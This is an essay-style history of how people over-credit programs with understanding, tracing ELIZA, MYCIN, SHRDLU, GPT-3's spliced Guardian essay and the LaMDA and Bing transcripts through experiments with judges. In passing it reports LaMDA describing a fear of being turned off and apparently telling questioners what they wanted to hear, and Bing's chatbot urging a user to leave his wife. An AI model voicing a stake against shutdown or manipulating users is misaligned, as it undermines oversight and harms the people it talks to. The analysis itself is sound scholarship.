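# Mistaking fluent output for understanding: the record in AI research from ELIZA and expert systems to language models

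## What it means to say that a program understands

Computer programs have produced readable English since the 1960s, and people have disagreed for about as long over how much such programs understand. The disagreement arises from the habit of treating a sensible reply as evidence of understanding. That evidence is good when the speaker is a person but less reliable when it is a program, as an exchange published in 1966 shows. A user of ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist, typed "my boyfriend made me come here", and the program printed "Your boyfriend made you come here". A therapist might have said the same, but ELIZA produced the reply by replacing "my" with "your" and "me" with "you". It would have turned "my toaster made me come here" into "Your toaster made you come here" in the same way, whereas a listener who understood the sentence would have noticed that a toaster can't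 do that.

### How three kinds of program produce an answer

ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, is the best-known scripted chatbot, a program for which a person writes the patterns to look for and the phrases to print in advance. It scans a sentence for keywords, takes the one with the highest rank, and fits pieces of the sentence into a stock reply. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes one of Weizenbaum's examples, in which "everybody" outranks "I", so a sentence with both words can draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without surprising anyone. According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, he set out to build a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, not a chatbot. Berry, Ciston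 and colleagues (2025) add that the system was much more sophisticated than its reputation suggests. Even so, the rule that produced the boyfriend reply contained no information about boyfriends.

An expert system draws conclusions in a narrow field from rules that its builders collected from human specialists. Each rule has an if-part and a then-part, as in this invented example: "If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is likely, with a weight of 0.7." The program prompts the user for facts, finds the rules that the facts satisfy, adds the conclusions to its stock of facts and repeats the process. Some systems instead start with a possible conclusion and look for facts that would support it. If the user asks why the program reached a conclusion, it can print the rules it used, in English. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, was an expert system that recommended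 treatment for bacterial infections.

An expert system's conclusions raise the same problem as a chatbot's replies. A doctor connects the word "meningitis" with a body, a course of illness and many facts that would make the diagnosis absurd. In the program, the word is a label that occurs in certain rules, and the program cannot take into account anything the rules leave out. A confident conclusion with reasons attached encourages readers to assume that the program knows the rest. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this point about a program reported to have found an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. In a passage excerpted in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017), he argues that readers of that description tacitly accept that the computer is dealing with the ideas of heat and water, when the program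 had no concepts of either.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then adjust each list based on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, notes that prediction alone did not teach the early GPT models to answer questions; they might rephrase a question instead. OpenAI's researchers corrected this with tens of thousands of human-written examples and a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions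 about large language models*, points out that this later training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge. Lin also warns that the training task does not fully describe the product, since a model may now work inside a system that searches documents, runs code and feeds the results back to the model.

The largest difference for anyone trying to judge these programs is that people wrote the rules for ELIZA and expert systems, but not for language models. One can read ELIZA's script and see what it lacks. Finding out what a language model has learned requires testing it or doing interpretability research, which tries to find the computations inside the network.

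### Ability and performance

Researchers share no single definition of understanding. A working definition is that a program understands a text if it can apply what the text says to new cases, draw the right consequences and notice when something does not fit. Teachers already use a similar test. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) observes that a good exam has to separate students who understand from those who memorized the answers, and that saying someone understands is a prediction about how they will do on tasks nobody has set yet. The paper goes further and locates understanding in a mental model that follows the structure of the subject, which is a claim about the student's mind as well as the answers.

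The exam also illustrates the distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what shows on a particular occasion), which Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 and which psychologists and linguists have used since. A student may perform well by cheating, or have the ability but perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it applies to machines without assuming human knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They compare a system that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Both may give the same answers to sums in the table, but only the second can add new numbers. It counts as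 competent even if its method is very different from a person's.

Not everyone accepts that behaviour, however varied, settles whether a program understands. The best-known argument that it cannot is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has studied human-machine communication since the 1980s, holds that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique since ELIZA. People come to understand one another by working out meaning together in open-ended situations, and Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, argues that no translation into digital input captures that capacity. Popescu-Belis thinks the answer depends on the criteria and that language models may understand language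 "in their own ways".

Part of this dispute is about what meaning is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the main positions. On one view, the meaning of words lies in their relation to things in the world and to a speaker's intentions, so text alone gives a model no access to it. On another, meaning lies in how words relate to other words, which a model can learn a great deal about from text. Freire and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's moves changed. Freire and colleagues caution that finding information inside a network does not show that the network makes proper use of it. The change in moves is some evidence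 that the Othello network does, but an Othello board is much simpler than the subjects of most conversations.

### Two errors

Over-attribution is crediting a system with an ability it lacks, and under-attribution is denying it an ability it has. Both are risky, because someone who over-attributes will rely on a program where it will fail, and someone who under-attributes will be unprepared for what it can do. Lin finds both errors in current slogans about language models, from "just autocomplete" to "protominds", and argues that each slogan treats a real feature of the models as a full account of them.

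The first error is called the ELIZA effect, a term people were already discussing in online forums by 1991. Two writers gave it the definitions people now quote. In 1995, Hofstadter described a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who did most to popularise the term, described a general tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". On her account, a little interactivity is enough for people to project their own complexity onto the machine. Gruber (2026) reproduces both definitions from the ELIZA Archaeology Project, whose members study the original program. Programmers have used the term more loosely. The *ELIZA effect* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, counts even the plus sign as an example, because people bring the idea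 of addition to it themselves. The entry describes the effect as useful in designing a programming language but hazardous in judging an AI system.

Both definitions contain a comparison, "than is warranted" and "than they really are", so the label applies only once somebody has established what the program can do. That was easy with ELIZA, but it is harder with the case that opens Gleick's 2026 review, *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave the text of a novel in progress to Claude, Anthropic's language model, found in the reply "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive", and concluded that Claude was conscious. Gleick treats this as a seduction. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues report, see a real difference between the two programs, because the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with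 ELIZA and holds up with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. It might, but we would also expect a system that has the ability to keep performing well under varied questioning. A long conversation that nobody designed as a test cannot distinguish a stronger ELIZA effect from real ability, and whether Claude is conscious, as Dawkins also claimed, is a separate question.

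Less has been written about under-attribution. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognize traits that animals share with humans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to people who dismiss a machine's capacity because it does not look human, or who hold models to standards that humans would not meet either. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away a model's successes but almost never its failures.

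How a model is tested can change how capable it appears. Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, because answering the question also required skill in talking about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects and verbs across deeply nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing. After being given a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

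Attributing a program's failure to something other than a missing ability can become an excuse. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is right that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability, but that point alone could be used to defend any claim that a program has one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks for independent evidence that something else caused the failure. Hu and Frank had such evidence, as did Lampinen, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the difference.

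The evidence is less clear for puzzles in which the solver must change one string of letters the way another was changed. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models matched or beat the average person at these. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did poorly without a tool for running code. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate task, and people solving the puzzle have to count too.

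### What a passed test is worth

A passed test is evidence of an ability only so far as a system without the ability would have failed it. The usual way to pass without the ability is a shortcut, a regularity in the questions that leads to right answers by another route. Probability theory makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a system has the ability; *a* the chance that it passes if it does; and *s* the chance that it passes by a shortcut if it does not. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is

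*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 systems have the ability, so *p* is 0.2, and 95% of those, or 190, pass the test. If a shortcut lets 70% of the other 800 pass, that adds 560. Of the 750 systems that pass, only 190 have the ability, so a pass raises the probability that a system has it from 0.2 to about 0.25. We learn almost nothing from a pass, even though able systems nearly always pass. Rewriting the questions so that the shortcut works only 10% of the time makes the test more discriminating. Just 80 of the 800 then pass, and the probability after a pass is 190 out of 270, or about 0.70.

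If the same shortcut works on every version of a test, passing ten versions is little more evidence of understanding than passing one.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that confusing instructions cause half of the able systems to fail, and that 90% of the others fail too. Then 100 able systems and 720 others fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is able only from 0.2 to about 0.12.

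In practice *s* is the hard number to estimate, because people seldom know what shortcuts a test allows until they look for them. In 2023 Kosinski gave GPT-3 a set of false-belief tasks, stories in which a character does not know that something has changed and the reader has to predict what the character will think. The model did about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still called for the same inference, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that performance dropped significantly. That raised the estimate of *s* for the original stories and so made Kosinski's result weaker evidence of understanding, though it did not show what later models can do.

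The starting value *p* also matters, and it explains some of the stubbornness on both sides. Someone who starts at 0.01 will rise to only about 0.09 after a pass on the better of the two invented tests. Someone who holds that understanding requires a living body starts at zero for any computer, and no test result can raise that value.

The table lists some of the main episodes and the kind of evidence used to judge each. In two cases, that evidence has not yet settled the question.

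| Date | Episode | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Users credit ELIZA with understanding | Its published rules | Over-attribution |
| 1979 | MYCIN recommends treatment for meningitis | Specialists rate its advice and that of doctors without knowing which is which | Advice as good as the doctors', in a narrow field |
| 2022–2023 | Models seem worse than people at nested grammar | A second trial with examples for the models | Under-attribution |
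| 2023 | GPT-3 passes children's false-belief tasks | Altered stories | Over-attribution on the first test |
| 2023 | A network learns Othello from moves alone | Inspection and alteration of its internal states | It represents the board |
| 2023–2024 | Models solve letter-string analogies | A shuffled alphabet | Disputed |
| 2025 | Judges chat with a person and with GPT-4.5 | The judges' verdicts | They more often take the model, playing a persona, for the person |
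| 2026 | Dawkins credits Claude with subtle understanding | Private conversation | Unsettled |

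## Published conversations and demonstrations

Printed exchanges are the oldest evidence about conversational programs, and still the evidence most people see. An exchange can show that a program gave these replies to these inputs at least once. Readers usually want to know how the program would respond to their own inputs, which requires knowing how it produces replies and how the printed ones were chosen.

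### One ELIZA reply, step by step

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained his program with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". He asked readers to imagine a foreigner who understands only the words "you" and "me" but wants to appear interested. The foreigner can still divide the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". ELIZA does this with a decomposition rule, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. A reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), then inserts the third piece to produce the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The program would insert any other words in the third position in the same way.

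DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA play a therapist, works in a slightly different order. It swaps the pronouns as it reads, so the sentence becomes "It seems that I hate you". The original "you" was a keyword, so the program tries the rules listed under that word from the top. The templates for "I remind you of" and "I are" (the swap leaves the verb unchanged) fail, and then (0 I 0 YOU) fits. That template has several reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation. It prints "Why do you think I hate you" the first time and "You like to think I hate you - don't you" the next, and a user might mistake this rotation for a change of mood.

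In the dialogue that made ELIZA famous, a young woman complains about men, her boyfriend and her father. When she types "Bullies" near the end, the program asks whether that is connected with her boyfriend having made her come there. The rules that Weizenbaum printed with the paper explain how the program could seem to have been listening throughout, like an insightful therapist. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program puts a copy of the sentence through one of four templates and stores the result. "Bullies" contains no keyword, so the program printed the oldest stored item. Another of the four templates would have produced "But your boyfriend made you come here", a baffling answer to "Bullies". In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that, apart from this last line, any continuity readers had found in the dialogue was an illusion,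 because each reply depended only on the sentence just before it.

### The therapist's licence

If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight they then credit to the listener. A travel agent who said the same thing would seem ignorant. The psychiatrist's role therefore made ELIZA's main weakness, its lack of knowledge about the world, look like technique.

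DOCTOR depended on the user's cooperation to seem convincing. Users were told beforehand to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and to stay in that role. Weizenbaum reported that the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly when a user left it. Someone who follows these instructions will avoid most of the sentences that would expose the program, and a reader of the printed dialogue can't see what the user avoided.

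Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper by observing that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it. An observer who thinks "I could have written that" moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios, and Weizenbaum said he wanted readers to change their minds about ELIZA in this way. He argued that a listener shows understanding by drawing valid conclusions from what he hears, and that keeping a conversation going does not prove it. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener can tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA discarded nearly everything the user typed, so it could not make this inference.

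Weizenbaum still thought some machine understanding was possible. In the 1967 paper he argued that people understand one another only well enough for some purpose, and that machines should be judged by the same standard. He described a new version of ELIZA that could calculate and that revealed the gaps in its understanding, which DOCTOR had concealed. When a user gave the radius of a ball as 10 and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user typed "no", accepted "sphere" instead, and got the right answer, 1256.6. Weizenbaum wrote that by the ordinary criteria of asking relevant questions and solving the problem, such programs "understood what they were being told". The claim is fair for narrow problems like this one. A transcript in which the program asks what a word means also gives readers more evidence of what it understands than one in which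 it never reveals a gap.

### The secretary and the psychiatrists

The best-known story about ELIZA's users has no transcript. In Weizenbaum's 1967 version, his secretary, who had long watched him work on the program, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum added that "of course" she knew she was talking to a machine, and he offered the story as proof of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

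Weizenbaum retold the story of his secretary's request for privacy with ELIZA in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, with nearly the same facts but a different lesson. He now used it to show how quickly people became emotionally involved with the computer, and wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston (2024) compare the two versions. Neither version includes what the secretary typed or what she believed. She may have been deluded about the program, but she may also just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, which appeared on paper in front of him. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that users credited ELIZA with too much understanding, and it was others who ran systematic experiments with them.

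Later writers have often treated the secretary and the young woman in the dialogue as the same person. Berry and Ciston left the question open. An informant who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told them the two were the same, but they could not confirm it, and they also considered that the young woman might be a composite of several users or an invention. In August 2024 they reported that they were highly certain of the secretary's name but were still debating how to acknowledge her.

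Some psychiatrists were more enthusiastic than the dialogue justified. Weizenbaum told the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1972 that many in the Cambridge area were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for treatment, while colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital advised caution. The most persistent advocate was Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had encouraged Weizenbaum's earlier programming work. In a 1966 article on a computer method of psychotherapy, Colby and two co-authors suggested that a time-shared computer might treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum's first response was mild, writing in 1967 that therapy was not his field and that unsolved technical problems would delay Colby's goal for a very long time.

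In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum made the objection a moral one, arguing that a computer should not do a therapist's work even if it could, because the work requires one person to recognise another's experience. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, replied in a hostile review called *An Unreasonable Book* that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people. He added that computer science could not do this, and that perhaps psychiatry couldn't either. Much of the dispute was about whether a treatment must involve understanding to count as one. A patient could conceivably improve by talking to a program that understands nothing, as some people do by keeping a journal. Only a trial with patients could show whether that happens, and Weizenbaum would have objected whatever the result.

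### What the archive added

For half a century, almost everyone who tried ELIZA was using a re-creation. Weizenbaum had published the DOCTOR script and a description of the program, but not its code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm BBN, wrote a Lisp version that spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A magazine printed a short BASIC version in 1977, and it reached home computer owners. In 2021 the researcher Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers at MIT and found a printout of the original code. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) gives its length as 411 lines of MAD-SLIP, a forgotten programming language.

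The printout showed that a user could type a plus sign to leave the conversation, inspect or change the rules, and then go back and try them. Hardly any of the copies had this feature. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got this "teaching" mode working again and used it to add a greeting mid-session. Berry and colleagues also found scripts unrelated to therapy: one tutored arithmetic, another engaged with a poet's work about Belsen, and a third parodied Richard Nixon. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used later versions that could run several scripts at once, though the code for those versions is still missing. *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for a more sophisticated ELIZA on this material. Most of the sophistication was in what the system offered script writers, and DOCTOR's replies still came from the rules Weizenbaum had printed in 1966.

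The papers also cast doubt on Weizenbaum's description of the dialogue as "a typical conversation". *ELIZA Reanimated* quotes Shrager's account of finding many unpublished conversations in the same papers, many of them edited by hand. Marino and Berry report that Weizenbaum submitted two dialogues with the article, one of them rather pedestrian, and that copies of the famous one carry handwritten changes. Berry and Ciston compare the surviving versions. In a draft of March 1965, when asked about her unhappiness, the woman replies, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with father". In the version printed in 1966, she first says that she needs some help, and then hopes to get along with her mother. The 1965 draft never mentions a mother, so the passage in which ELIZA asks the woman who else in her family takes care of her must have been added later.

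Although someone altered the text, Weizenbaum did not necessarily invent ELIZA's half of it. Lane and colleagues ran the recovered program with the published script, typed in the woman's lines, and got the published replies in all but two places. In both, the recovered code, which is earlier than the version in Weizenbaum's paper, lacks a function that the script needs. Marino and Berry had already shown how closely the dialogue depends on small details. The woman tells ELIZA that it is not very aggressive, "but I think you don't want me to notice that", and ELIZA responds only to the first half. According to Weizenbaum's paper, the program cut sentences at commas and full stops. If it had cut only there, it would have replied "What makes you think I am not very aggressive but you think I don't want you to notice that". The program must also have cut at "but". The paper doesn't mention this,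 but the recovered code confirms it.

Marino and Berry believe Weizenbaum used the transcript to adjust the system until the exchange had more resonance, not that he manufactured the dialogue. If so, a successful rerun is weaker evidence than it looks. It confirms that the rules produce these replies to these sentences, but someone may have adjusted the rules and sentences to fit each other.

*Eliza, Part 1* (2011) disputes that the dialogue was "typical", reporting from experience with the program that breakdowns were at least as common as surprisingly apt replies. If each of the dialogue's 15 replies had an independent 80% chance of passing without embarrassment, a conversation of that length would run clean about 3.5% of the time (0.8 to the 15th power). Yet a researcher with thirty such conversations would have about two chances in three of finding at least one clean one to print. Such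 selection makes a clean dialogue weaker evidence, even if nobody changes a word.

### SHRDLU

SHRDLU is evidence that not every impressive early dialogue relied on tricks as ELIZA's did. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT between about 1968 and 1970 and described it at length in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972). A screen displayed a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids, a box and a robot hand. The user typed orders, questions and new facts in English, and the program moved the objects and answered.

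SHRDLU turned phrases into small programs. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it built a procedure that searched its record of the table for a red block with equal sides and a pyramid on top. It could also check that record while parsing a sentence. In "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the words "on the block" may describe the pyramid or say where to put it. If the record showed no blue pyramid on a block, SHRDLU dropped the first reading and tried the second.

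The program turned commands into goals. To pick up a red block with a green one on it, it had to find a space for the green one and move it there first, and the planning component worked this out without the user specifying these steps. The program also recorded which goal had led to which action. When Winograd asked why it had done something, it printed the goal above that action, and repeated "why" questions eventually led to the answer "because you asked me to". The program also used this record of objects and events to help determine what "it" or "the green one" referred to.

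One passage of the SHRDLU dialogue meets the test that Weizenbaum had set for ELIZA. Winograd told the program that the blue pyramid was his, that he owned blocks that were not red, and that he owned nothing that supported a pyramid. He then asked whether he owned anything in the box, and it listed the blue block and the blue pyramid. Nobody had told it that he owned the blue block. It inferred this from a general statement and the block's colour and position, which a program that only rearranged the user's words could not have done. In another passage, he defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program reported that there were none and then built one. By the working definition of understanding, SHRDLU understood some English about blocks.

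SHRDLU understood little beyond its simulated table of blocks. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that it tested ownership only by checking whether an object had the tag "owned". It could list what someone owned but had no concept of buying, lending or theft. Drew McDermott later coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for names that overstate what the code does. SHRDLU's methods also relied on conditions that most subjects lack. The program had a complete and correct list of everything that existed, nothing changed unless the program changed it, and a few properties settled every question of fact. A bigger vocabulary would not have supplied those conditions for a conversation about a marriage or a contract. And because the program's grammar, meaning and reasoning components depended so heavily on one another, each addition could disturb the rest. Later in the 1970s Terry Winograd,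 who wrote SHRDLU, criticised programs of this kind as too literal, because they assembled meanings from the words alone, whereas a listener treats words as hints.

In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd also said that he had worked through the famous dialogue "very carefully", line by line, to prepare it. The program would probably have handled a new question close in form and content to one in the dialogue, he said, but he never tried to make it work for a stranger who wanted to move blocks around. The pressure was to produce something he could demonstrate. That was normal at the time, and the organisers of the 1954 Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration had also chosen their sentences in advance.

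Even with this admission, SHRDLU differs from ELIZA. Winograd published its workings, and its inferences in the dialogue follow from general procedures, not from answers stored for the occasion. Readers could not tell from the dialogue how far this ability extended. They saw dozens of varied questions and naturally supposed that thousands more would work, but Winograd had made SHRDLU reliable on little more than the questions in print.

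### An essay and an interview

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that summer. According to a note below the article, the newspaper had asked for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI and had supplied an opening paragraph. Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, fed these to the model, which produced eight essays. The editors took what they considered the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. They said that editing the piece was no different from editing a human's work and took less time than many human pieces do.

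Splicing eight GPT-3 essays into one article differs in an important way from editing a human writer's work. An editor who trims one person's article is still working with a single line of argument, which the writer had to hold together. With eight essays to splice, the editor can supply the coherence, and readers in 2020 wanted to know whether GPT-3 could stay coherent over several hundred words. Having eight essays also makes it easier to find good passages. If only one passage in five were good, an editor with eight candidates for a given place in the article would still find a good one 83% of the time. Daniel Leufer, an AI policy researcher, objected that it would have been interesting to see the eight originals. The *Guardian* said it could have run any one of them whole, which may be true, and printing them would have settled the question. Language models can now write a coherent article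 in a single attempt, but that does not make the spliced article good evidence about GPT-3.

The conversation that Blake Lemoine published in June 2022 had larger consequences. Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had been testing LaMDA, an unreleased language model built for dialogue, and came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. LaMDA's replies in the transcript include a description of a fear of being turned off and a statement that it is "in fact, a person". An accompanying note disclosed that he and a colleague had joined several sessions into one and edited their own prompts for readability, but not LaMDA's replies. A version that circulated inside Google put the number of conversations at nine and acknowledged that the order of some exchanges had changed.

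A language model's reply depends on everything that precedes it, so a reader who sees an altered question cannot know which words produced the answer, even if the reply itself is unedited. The prompts Lemoine printed are also leading. Early on, he tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. Agreement was the most likely continuation whether or not LaMDA had any experiences.

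Two people tried something close to the control missing from Lemoine's conversation with LaMDA. Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post*, who broke the story, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine replied that Tiku had never treated it as a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. He may well be right, but if LaMDA adapted its account of itself to the questioner, its answers to Lemoine lose their value as testimony too. The AI researcher Janelle Shane then interviewed GPT-3 about being a squirrel, and it described running up and down trees. Google had already demonstrated LaMDA speaking as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane in 2021.

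Google placed Lemoine on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July 2022. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA without, as far as the company knew, making similar claims. Google did not publish the review, and it had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The number of employees who were not persuaded is also weak evidence. But the burden of proof was on Lemoine, and the squirrel example shows that a system can produce a fluent first-person account of an inner life it does not have. The example does not settle whether LaMDA had experiences of some other kind.

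### What a usable transcript discloses

In all four cases somebody selected, edited or rehearsed the material. Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, and these are ones whose preparation later became known. At least one prominent exchange became famous without editing. In February 2023 the *New York Times* printed the full transcript of Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Publishing a complete transcript removes doubts about editing but not about selection. This conversation reached the front page because it was bizarre, and millions of dull ones from the same weeks did not.

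Part of the remedy is record-keeping. A reader needs the name and version of the system, any hidden instructions, the tools it could use, and every input in its original wording and order. The record should also include the instructions given to the human, since DOCTOR worked much better with users who had agreed to play patients. If an editor shortens the text for print, the full log should be available beside it. In *Conversations about conversational code*, Marino, Weil and colleagues (2026) needed four years of work on recovered code to find the kind of discrepancies that a complete log would have shown at once.

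Readers also need to know how many conversations took place and how the published one was chosen. For SHRDLU, it would have been more useful to disclose which sentences Winograd had used while building the program, so that readers could give more weight to the others. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an honest report includes the results of several runs.

A transcript is more useful when outsiders can question the same system themselves. Lemoine's readers could not, because Google had not released LaMDA, but Lane and colleagues have made the restored ELIZA free to download. Although the program crashes on the input "you are 999 today", it reproduces most of the famous conversation when a user types the woman's lines.

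## Experiments with human judges

An experiment can show how often people take a program for a person and what changes their minds, because it collects many people's decisions under known conditions, whereas a published conversation leaves each reader to decide how much the program understood. Before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum proposed a half-serious way to score how well a program fools people, in a 1962 magazine article about a program that played the board game gomoku. In the article, which Shrager quotes at length, he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. The program's score is the percentage of observers it fools multiplied by the time they take to catch on, so a program that fools half its observers for ten minutes scores the same as one that fools all of them for five.

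The score depends on the observers as much as on the program. If observers are willing to supply most of the meaning themselves, a program that contributes very little can score well. Sociological experiments from before ELIZA suggest that people will supply a great deal.

### A counsellor who answered at random

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of one another. He ran the first of his yes-or-no experiments in 1946 and described a later version in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten students that they were helping to explore alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student explained a personal problem to a supposed counsellor, then asked yes-or-no questions about it over a microphone. After every answer, the student switched off the microphone and recorded what they made of it. Garfinkel had chosen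 the answers in advance using a table of random numbers.

The students took the answers as advice. They often said they immediately saw what the counsellor meant, and when they did not, they asked another question to find out. If two answers conflicted, a student might decide that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind. Working out what the answers meant typically left people more satisfied with the conversation.

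The answers did not depend on the student's problem, so the student's satisfaction could not measure how well the counsellor understood it. It was still reasonable for the students to take the answers seriously, because Garfinkel had told them that a counsellor was listening, and counsellors usually have a reason for saying no.

Weizenbaum described much the same process in 1967 and noted a limit to it. An odd reply can raise a speaker's opinion of his partner, because the speaker thinks up a more complicated interpretation to explain it. If these rationalisations become too massive or start to contradict each other, the speaker's image of his partner may collapse, and he concludes that the partner is "not, after all, as smart as I thought".

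### ELIZA's experimental subjects

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed an experiment in which subjects would believe that a person in another room was typing ELIZA's replies. The experimenter would make ELIZA worse step by step to find the point at which they stopped believing this. The experimenter could also vary what subjects heard about their partner beforehand. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum outlined a second paper on such experiments but never got beyond the draft.

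Three researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, ran experiments with ELIZA and published them in two articles in 1967. They used their own script, YapYap. In an ordinary conversation both parties adjust to each other, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. ELIZA let the researchers hold one party steady and study the other. In an exchange that Berry and Ciston reproduce, a subject reports being very depressed, and the program returns a request to hear more about these feelings. The subject explains that the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program returns a request to elaborate a little.

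The hospital researchers complained that ELIZA's plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", which distracted people from its value for research. They were not mainly interested in whether ELIZA could pass for a person. A writer in an online discussion, *Was the ELIZA effect real*, objected that every primary source on the effect seemed to be Weizenbaum, who had an interest in making the program sound engrossing. The hospital team had no such interest, and they too found people arguing over ELIZA's intelligence. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Team ELIZA describe finding printouts of the subjects' conversations among Garfinkel's papers. Shrager reports that the YapYap script reproduces those conversations exactly, so nobody appears to have edited the program's replies.

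Garfinkel had the printouts because he spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he discussed ELIZA with the hospital team. He disagreed with the view Weizenbaum later summed up as "delusional thinking". In Garfinkel's account, ELIZA and the user each supply half of every exchange, and you cannot understand what ELIZA is doing "until you get the other violinist". People talking to one another assume that their partner is competent, let unclear remarks pass and wait for later ones to explain them. Users did the same with ELIZA. He thought the meaning they arrived at was a real product of that work, and that calling it a delusion explained nothing.

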